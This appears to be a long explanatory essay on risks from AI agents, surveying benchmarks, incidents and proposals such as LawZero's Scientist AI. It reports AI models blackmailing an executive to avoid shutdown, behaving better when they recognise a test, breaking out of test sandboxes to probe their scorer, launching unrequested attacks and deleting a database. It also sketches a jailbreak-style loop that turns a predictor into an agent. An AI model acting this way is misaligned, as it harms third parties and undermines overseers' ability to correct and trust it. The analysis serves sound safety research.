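### What agents do when someone asks for harm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. It contains 110 basic tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that take several steps with simulated tools. Refusal rates at the time ranged from about 1% for Mistral Large 2 to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the test on newer models and reports refusal rates of 35.2% to 94.3%. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, cut DeepSeek 3.2's refusals from 47.7% to zero and Gemini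 3 Pro's from 61.9% to 44.9%.

These figures don't compare agents with matching chatbots, so they can't isolate the effect of autonomy. But their wide range does show that two agents with the same tools and permissions can differ greatly in which requests they comply with, depending on the model.

How testers present a harmful task also affects whether an agent complies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two tests of a model called Beam. One placed Beam partway through a scripted task, at a point where the next step was unsafe, and Beam never complied. In the other, an auditing program interacted with Beam as the task unfolded, and Beam complied with 14.5% of harmful requests. The scripted test is easier to repeat and allows fair comparisons between models, but Beam's perfect score on it would have been badly misleading alone. Neither test covered offensive hacking or weapons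 of mass destruction.

An agent can also do harm without any hidden goal, by being too willing to do what people ask. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people made requests to agents that belonged to someone else. The agents complied with most of the requests, refusing only those that looked plainly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records. A chatbot without access to the owner's email could not have disclosed them.

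### Blackmail at a fictional company

People who fear losing control of AI worry about agents that do harm nobody asked for. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers for this behavior by putting them to work at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and, in other messages, that he is having an affair. The model can send messages without approval, so it could blackmail him, though nobody suggests it.

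Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. In a related scenario about leaking company secrets, almost all the models leaked nothing when they faced no threat of replacement and no conflict between their goal and the company's. The threat and the conflict therefore seem to have caused the bad behaviour.

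The argument about instrumental goals predicts this behavior, but a model might also produce it by imitating the many stories in which a character finds a compromising letter and uses it. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, though the harm to the executive would be much the same under either.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, because the models had few other options and the incriminating emails were easy to find, as they rarely would be in a real inbox. Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often office agents will commit blackmail. The experiment tested whether safety training reliably rules out blackmail, and a single clear case would have been enough to show that it doesn't.

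Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This problem is worse with newer models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A low rate of misbehaviour in a recent model could mean that developers have fixed the behaviour or that the model recognised the test.

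### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

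METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. This looks like an early relative of reward tampering, because agents that were supposed to solve problems targeted the program that graded them. It is poor evidence of a drive to survive or take power, since an agent whose only goal is a high score on one test also has a reason to study the scorer.

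The 700 agents shared a board and presumably influenced one another, so it would be wrong to infer that a lone agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack. The break-in counts as roughly one event when estimating how often such incidents happen. The number of agents matters more when estimating how bad they could be, since hundreds of cooperating agents can try things that one can't.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, about nine days after the attack began. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

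Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during hacking tests that staff had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Part of the fault was human, because the agents had been instructed to hack and the practice targets had not been separated from real systems. In the same badly configured tests, a passive model would only have produced text.

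The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested for such behaviour. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs (about 8%). *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a separate test in which AISI gave agents a hacking task in a fully simulated environment. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

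AISI ran Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. The result is relevant to what could happen inside a company that tests or trains a model without those filters, but it does not describe the version customers use.

Agents have also caused harm in ordinary work. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a coding agent had deleted a software company's database and then apologised (*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent could do this because it had permission to delete the data, and it needed no hacking or hidden motive. Such accidents are probably far more common than break-ins, although companies have little reason to announce them.

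### How long can an agent work alone?

METR also measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

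Later models are close to the limit of what the test can reliably measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short. A claim that one recent model has twice the horizon of another may therefore mean very little.

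The hours measure how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish much sooner. They also assume a 50% chance of success, which is too low for most unsupervised work. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about five hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%. Real failures are less regular, but the calculation shows why a long horizon does not make it sensible to leave an agent alone for a day.

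Time horizons measure capability, although they are often used as a measure of autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner can't do any of METR's tasks, but it has more autonomy than a model with a 16-hour horizon that needs a person to approve each of its actions. Greater capability is likely to lead to greater autonomy, because nobody would delegate a day's work to an agent that gets lost after four minutes, while the owner of a more capable agent loses money every time it stops to ask permission. This link makes capability and autonomy even harder to separate in records of what has gone wrong.

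### Autonomy or ability?

The agents in the break-ins were also general-purpose systems and among the most capable of their time. Used as chatbots, the same models could have explained how to attack a company, but a person would have had to carry out the attack, so autonomy was probably necessary for these incidents. It was clearly not sufficient, since neither an agent that could only play Go nor one built on a 2022 chatbot would have managed the break-ins.

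AISI's comparison gives some idea of how much the model matters. Astra and Sol were both agents, so having autonomy can't explain why Astra completed the unrequested attack more than four times as often. Astra may have been better at finishing the attack or more inclined to start it, and the rate of completed attacks combines the two. Counting attempts separately from successes would help to distinguish capability from propensity.

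The chat comparisons hold the model fixed, but most of the harm in them is a bad answer or a forbidden call to a simulated tool. The incidents involved real victims but had no control group. A more convincing experiment would recreate, in a sealed environment, the conditions that led to a break-in, and run the same model with and without human approval of each step.

None of these events came close to causing millions of deaths. That is mildly reassuring about the systems of 2026, but it is little evidence about the chance of a rare disaster involving more capable ones. No one permanently lost control, either. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them. The agents didn't prevent either response, and nothing METR reported about their motives suggests that they were trying to.

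## Would AI systems that do not act be safe?

If an AI system can only answer questions, a bad plan has no effect until a person carries it out. Such passive systems are an obvious alternative to agents, but they can still have goals. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, so a chatbot might learn to flatter or mislead its users to win their approval. A non-agentic system, which would have no goals about how the world turns out, is much harder to build than a passive one. Developers can easily remove a model's tools, but nobody knows how to confirm that it has no such goals.

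### Oracles, tools and services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, whether with an essay or a yes or no. He did not think this limit made them safe. An oracle whose goal was to answer correctly might do better with more computers, which would give it a reason to acquire them. But he thought people could get some use even from an oracle they didn't trust, by asking for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

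Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but does not drive the car.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied later that year that the comparison was misleading. Programmers know what makes a route good, and a driver can easily judge one. A plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps and far more side effects, and the tool would have to select which ones to report. To select well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, which is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build. This is a good argument against relying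 on a person to approve a superhuman tool's plans. It is weaker for modest tools, because people can check a short program or a travel itinerary fairly well. A tool that fails to report a side effect is also less bad than an agent that works to bring it about.

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that powerful AI had to be a single system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task and together could do anything a general agent could. One might translate documents, another design bridges, and another build new services on request. He uses translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe, since a translation system can contain extensive knowledge of the world without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given. AI research also consists of tasks, so services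 could speed up the development of better services without any agent rewriting itself.

Drexler also partly answers the worry about persuasive plans. Suppose a service recommends medical treatments. If its developers reward it for how patients fare after reading its advice, it has an incentive to manipulate them into choosing the treatment it rates best. Rewarding it instead for predicting how patients would fare under each treatment removes that incentive, because its score doesn't depend on which treatment a patient picks. He concedes that competition may still favour services whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

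He also does not claim that a world of services would be safe. It could empower criminals, produce addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build. He calls for more study of how to prevent combined services from behaving like an agent. This last problem is serious because services with narrow jobs can together do what an agent does, for example if one plans, another writes code and a third runs it.

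### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is now working on it.

The Scientist AI proposal names affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three "pillars of agency". Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts both of the others, so that one restriction remains if the other fails.

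*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a generator proposes hypotheses, explanations and arguments, and an estimator assigns probabilities to statements. The generator may produce self-serving arguments, but it can do nothing without the estimator's approval, so only the estimator has to be neutral.

The training data would also differ from a chatbot's. An ordinary language model trained often enough on the sentence "the Earth is flat" learns to repeat it. LawZero's method, which it calls contextualization, would instead record that a particular person wrote those words at a particular time, which is true even if the claim is false. The estimator would then have to infer from all the evidence whether the claim is true. Contextualization should also make the system less likely to copy human motives. A story about a robot that begs its owner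 not to switch it off would enter the data as something an author wrote, and the estimator would have to explain why somebody wrote it rather than continue the story.

To estimate a probability, the system would ideally average over every theory that might explain its data, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. In the standard version of this approach, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight.

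The averaging is meant to make the system cautious. Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight, and one predicts that the drug will kill 10% of patients while the other predicts no deaths. Averaging them gives a predicted death rate of 5%. An ordinary neural network might fit only the second theory and give a high probability that the drug is safe.

The estimator would also screen its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the surrounding software uses the estimator to calculate the chance of serious harm if the user sees the answer and if the user sees nothing. The estimator finds a 30% chance of harm from releasing the answer, so the software withholds it.

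### What the safety argument proves

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the estimator, which it calls the Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if its answers, even after the screening, would raise the odds of a specified disaster by more than its designers accept.

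The argument compares predictors that are about equally inaccurate, which the paper groups into "loss bands". Two predictors in the same band can be wrong about entirely different things, and most errors have nothing to do with any disaster. To bring about one that takes many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger over and over, on just the right questions. The theorem says that, at every stage of training:

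chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, because this limit applies within each band and therefore to the average over all the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

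All the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. The wider case for safety relies on these assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training.
- Training does not happen to concentrate on them.
- Training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The paper calls this consequence invariance.
- The data and the starting weights of theories are neutral, and nobody has chosen them in order to cause harm.
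- The screening would be good enough if the predictor were perfectly honest.

The last assumption could fail even with a very strict screen. If every released answer multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, each would look harmless, but 1,000 such answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The paper acknowledges that small risks can accumulate and leaves the necessary limit on total risk to be worked out for a concrete design.

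To illustrate how rare dangerous predictors might be, the paper gives the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If each of those 10,000 errors had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors like these probably wouldn't be independent. A predictor that failed to recognise growing emotional dependence would misjudge most of the replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 1,000 had this flaw, R could be as high as one in 1,000. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect overall accuracy.

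A simpler result doesn't need the assumption about training. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the honest average over theories, and would then be safe if the screening is adequate. This is little evidence that a system trained with a realistic amount of computing power would be safe.

*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments. It specifies what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished method, and it says that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. As a test, it proposes training many predictors from different random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it. Some of the underlying methods exist, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had used them to infer theories only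 in particular fields and only when the theories were short. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. For now, the safety case is a reason to try building the system but does not show that the system would be safe.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still change the world, because people act on what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the public forecast is 10%, because depositors stay calm, and a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The 10% forecast has an average penalty of 0.09, and the 99% forecast has one of about 0.01. A system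 that learned to minimise these penalties over time would therefore do better by causing the bank run, even if it had no goal concerning banks.

Consequence invariance is supposed to remove this incentive. The Predictor learns from a fixed record of the past, so its training never rewards a forecast for influencing what happens to the bank. The rule also forbids developers to train several versions, release them and keep the most accurate, though most companies would consider this ordinary quality control. Selecting versions this way would favour those that steer events.

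*Safety from Honesty* uses a toy example to show what the rule prevents. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct. A fully consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it would have to treat mirror-image futures alike. Any pull towards +5 would need an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that it has not analysed how much protection the rule gives in more realistic cases.

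The bank's regulator still needs a way to choose which forecast to publish. LawZero would have the software query the Predictor about what would happen if a forecast of 10%, 50% or 99% were published. The software would then use a written rule to choose among the forecasts that would come true, such as picking the one least likely to cause harm. The system as a whole would then slightly steer events, but people could read and change the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

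### Could goals appear anyway?

Training might produce a system with goals that nobody rewarded. For example, a network that learns to predict how people plan might develop its own mechanism for planning, which might end up serving the network's own goals.

Fornasiere and colleagues reply that the estimator starts as a random network, which has no coherent goals, and that training pushes it towards a disinterested ideal, which has none either. They accept that the difficulty is what happens between these two points. Another part of the safety case is that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long deception harder. This helps less than it might seem to, because a predictor with a constant bias gives biased answers every time without any memory of earlier ones.

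The generator might help to expose a hidden goal, since it has to put its reasons into words and the estimator has to rate them as convincing. But a neural network can represent things it never expresses in words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge". *Safety from Honesty* claims only a partial solution to it.

Even so, Scientist AI would improve on present methods by avoiding two known sources of unwanted goals. Chatbots learn first by imitating people, who have goals, and then by earning approval, which is itself a goal. Scientist AI would not be trained in either way, though it might still acquire unwanted goals from sources that nobody has thought of.

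### From predictor to agent

A scaffold could turn Scientist AI into an agent, just as it can turn a chatbot into one. Bengio and colleagues describe how a program could do this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. LawZero hopes to prevent this in a public version by having it refuse questions about how agents would behave.

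A determined user might get around that restriction with a program that lists 20 possible actions and asks the AI, for each one, how likely the goal would be if somebody took that action. The program would then take the most promising action, add the result to the next set of questions and repeat. Fifty steps would take 1,000 questions, none of which mentions an agent. Screening for harm might still catch a dangerous plan, but it would have to recognise the danger from small, innocent-looking pieces.

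As a defence, Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of Scientist AI judge whether each answer is too risky to release. They say this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Anyone who stole the model could leave the guardrail out, because it is a separate step in the surrounding software.

The safety case does not cover agents built in this way. According to its abstract, the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between predictors. People could at least inspect the goal of an agent built on an honest predictor, because it would be written down in the loop, but the goal could still be a bad one. For example, if someone told the agent to minimise the number of open customer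 complaints, it would use the plan most likely to achieve that, even if the plan was to close them all unread.

### Would anyone choose the passive version?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tool AIs will lose to agents even if the tools are safer, partly because agents are faster. Suppose a model takes one minute to write a piece of code, and a programmer takes ten minutes to run it and paste back the error message. Twenty rounds take 220 minutes. If the model can run the code itself, the same twenty rounds might take less than half an hour.

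He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own experiments, reading and lines of thought can learn more from the same effort than one that waits for people to supply the data. Bengio and colleagues dispute that learning this way requires an agent. They think a predictor could work out which experiments would be most informative and leave people to run them. That might preserve much of the scientific benefit, but people would run the experiments no faster than before.

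AI products released since 2025 mostly support Gwern's prediction. In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, which used a web browser on a person's behalf, and that July it added a more general agent to ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules all edit files and run programs, whereas earlier coding assistants mainly suggested code for a programmer to accept. In each case, the company gave tools to a general-purpose model that could have remained a chatbot.

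The same products also show some demand for human control. Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order, and Claude Code by default asks permission before it runs many commands. But Claude Code also has a setting that skips these requests, whose name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic evidently knew the risk and expected some customers to want an agent that doesn't stop to ask.

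People still use chatbots, search engines and translation software, and for many questions they only want an answer, so the releases do not show that tools will disappear. Drexler's argument that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI also still holds. A company can let an agent fix its software without letting it decide what the company should sell. His broader claim that general agents would offer no compelling value looks much weaker now that developers have put so much effort into building them.

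LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety case, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There could still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because customers often want finished work more than an accurate forecast. LawZero's plans partly allow for this. Bengio and colleagues hope to persuade developers to favour non-agentic AI, but they accept that some will build agents anyway, and propose Scientist AI as a guardrail that would block an agent's harmful actions. The agent's owner would then have to pay for a second system, at least as capable as the agent, to check its actions. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions of the Predictor, which the safety case does not cover.

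## Why would generality make an AI system more dangerous?

A chess program could run unsupervised without hurting anyone, because its moves affect only the game. The agents that companies now sell can do much more, since most of them run on general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues mainly want to limit an AI system's goals and affordances, but they also consider limiting its intelligence by keeping it narrow.

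### Plans that need many skills

Suppose an AI agent is trying to shut down a country's power grid. It might have to break into computers, move money, deceive staff, understand grid engineering and hide its tracks. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of these, its chance of succeeding at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If its chance at the engineering step is only 10%, the total falls to about 7%. A specialist with a 99% chance of breaking into the computers and a 10% chance at each of the other steps would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts.

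This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent gets one try at each. If it could attempt the engineering ten times without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at that step would rise from 10% to 65%, and its chance of completing the plan from 7% to 43%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can't buy help. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that a missing skill often doesn't stop an AI system. For example, a system that is bad at solving Rubik's Cubes can pay or persuade a person to solve them. An agent that hired an engineer with an 80% chance of success would complete the plan about 52% of the time. But the engineer might ask what the work was for, or call the police. Breadth therefore matters most for skills that an agent can't hire without revealing itself.

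An AI system could be dangerous without any single model having every skill. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Many smaller systems working together could meet this bar without amounting to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The bar is deliberately low, and the paper accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. Still, a ban on broad models would achieve little if people could combine narrow ones just as easily.

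### Hacking skills that came with coding

Developers may not be able to choose which skills a general-purpose model gains. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic called this strength "a direct result of that broader capability", because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weaknesses. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model had no specialised training in hacking, and the danger came from general improvements that every other leading developer was also pursuing.

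If that is right, a company can't keep a model harmless just by not teaching it anything harmful. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same argument about other abilities in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They say a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people want might learn to manipulate them.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though. Outsiders can't easily check a company's account of its own training. Finding bugs is also part of a programmer's job, so hacking is very close to what Anthropic was deliberately improving. SecurityWeek quotes the company as crediting "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". A narrow model trained only to write software might also have learned to hack. The case shows that improving one skill can improve closely related ones, but it gives little reason to expect a model that gets better at French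 poetry to get better at virology.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured these skills with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

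AISI then received a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference. But the later checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

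The many-skills calculation helps explain why results like these can change quickly. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) express a similar concern in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, writing that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into small footholds and combine those into complete attacks.

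The simulated company was an easy target because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once inside their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The test also doesn't separate breadth from skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview made a "striking leap" over earlier models on many different benchmarks. Comparing it with a model that was trained only on software, and writes software equally well, would show how much of its hacking ability depended on other knowledge.

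### When a fault spreads to other fields

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, often with a small set of examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) summarises the finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning on something as narrow as insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

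That paper reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download, by fine-tuning it on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell less, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing case. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning altered something the model uses for both.

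A program that only gave financial advice could not have failed this way, because it would have had no other behaviour to corrupt. A bank could adapt a general-purpose model for its own use, test it only on banking, and never learn that it now gives dangerous answers about medicine. But the researchers in these experiments chose harmful training data, and a bank that used sensible examples might never see the effect. The experiments also measured only what the models wrote, so they do not show that an agent would act on the same faults.

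Repairs can spread too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original Llama and added it to the damaged one as it wrote. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before the damage, but they removed only about 40% to 50% of the misaligned answers. The correction therefore undid only part of the damage caused by the bad set of examples.

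### Too many uses to test

A hospital program that calculates drug doses has a limited set of inputs, and testers can cover most of the important ones. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

If testers try 10,000 requests and see no serious failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a model that handles 100 million requests a day, that would still allow up to about 30,000 serious failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange when customers keep finding new uses.

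A failed test can also be hard to interpret. AISI's second simulated attack was meant to test skill with industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them. As AISI pointed out, this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Another problem, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that some published benchmark scores came from an early version of the model, while companies received a much stronger one.

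Emergent misalignment adds to the testers' work, because a fault may appear in a field unrelated to its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might use this to decide which questions to check first, although they would still have to think of the questions.

### The same mistake everywhere

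A model's failures can do more harm when more places use it. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with an AI system that has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If every hospital uses a different system and the faults are independent, about ten hospitals will have trouble each year, and nearby hospitals can take their patients. If they all use the same model and its faults strike everywhere at once, each year there is a 99% chance that no hospital has trouble and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten a year in both cases, but when every hospital fails at once, none can take another's patients.

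Generality makes an AI system more dangerous because the same model can work in banks, power companies and government offices. These organisations may connect their agents, so that one agent's error becomes another's input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes network effects and destabilising dynamics among seven factors that can contribute to failures between agents. Grey and Segerie count cascading failures across connected infrastructure among the risks that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

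A specialized product can also fail in many places at once if it is widely used. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

Sharing a model has advantages too. Its developer can test it more thoroughly than 1,000 hospitals could each test their own, and one repair fixes every copy. The faults would also be less uniform than in the example, because customers give the model different instructions, tools and permissions. Whether the shared model is safer overall depends on how much less often it fails and how much worse it is when every copy fails at once.

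### What generality does for defence

The skill that lets a model break into software also lets it find flaws for people to fix. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair important software first.

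How much this helps depends on the defenders' head start. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its makers find and fix 99% of them. An attacker with the same model needs only one of the remaining ten. The makers would be much safer if they had a year to keep searching before attackers got an equally good model, and if their customers installed the updates. When Anthropic later widened access in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

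Thorstad's point that broadly trained models understand people better also counts in favour of generality. But that understanding protects people only if the agent acts on it, and the damaged Llama could presumably still identify good advice.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that even a well-aligned superintelligence could be dangerous, because a generally intelligent being can change the world faster than it can predict the results. The paper makes this conditional on the evolutionary claim that, over long enough periods, general intelligence does a species more harm than good. There is very little evidence for that claim, and humans, the obvious example, have not gone extinct. Intelligence also improves prediction, which is how people learned that leaded petrol was poisoning them. The argument works only if the gap between what a system can change and what it can foresee keeps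 widening as its intelligence grows, and that gap might just as well narrow.

### Is general intelligence the wrong thing to measure?

*Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor guide to which AI systems pose the greatest risks. Its main objection is that the concept doesn't account for how other agents affect what a system can do and which strategies it will choose.

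Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is the standard definition in this field. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that this measures what matters for control, since the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically win. An environment can contain other agents, but the definition gives them no special importance, so a system could score well by mastering video games, board games and driving.

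*Defining dangerous AI* replaces this with "power-intelligence", an agent's ability to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. A system counts as dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. The article examines relations of competition, dependence and complementarity.

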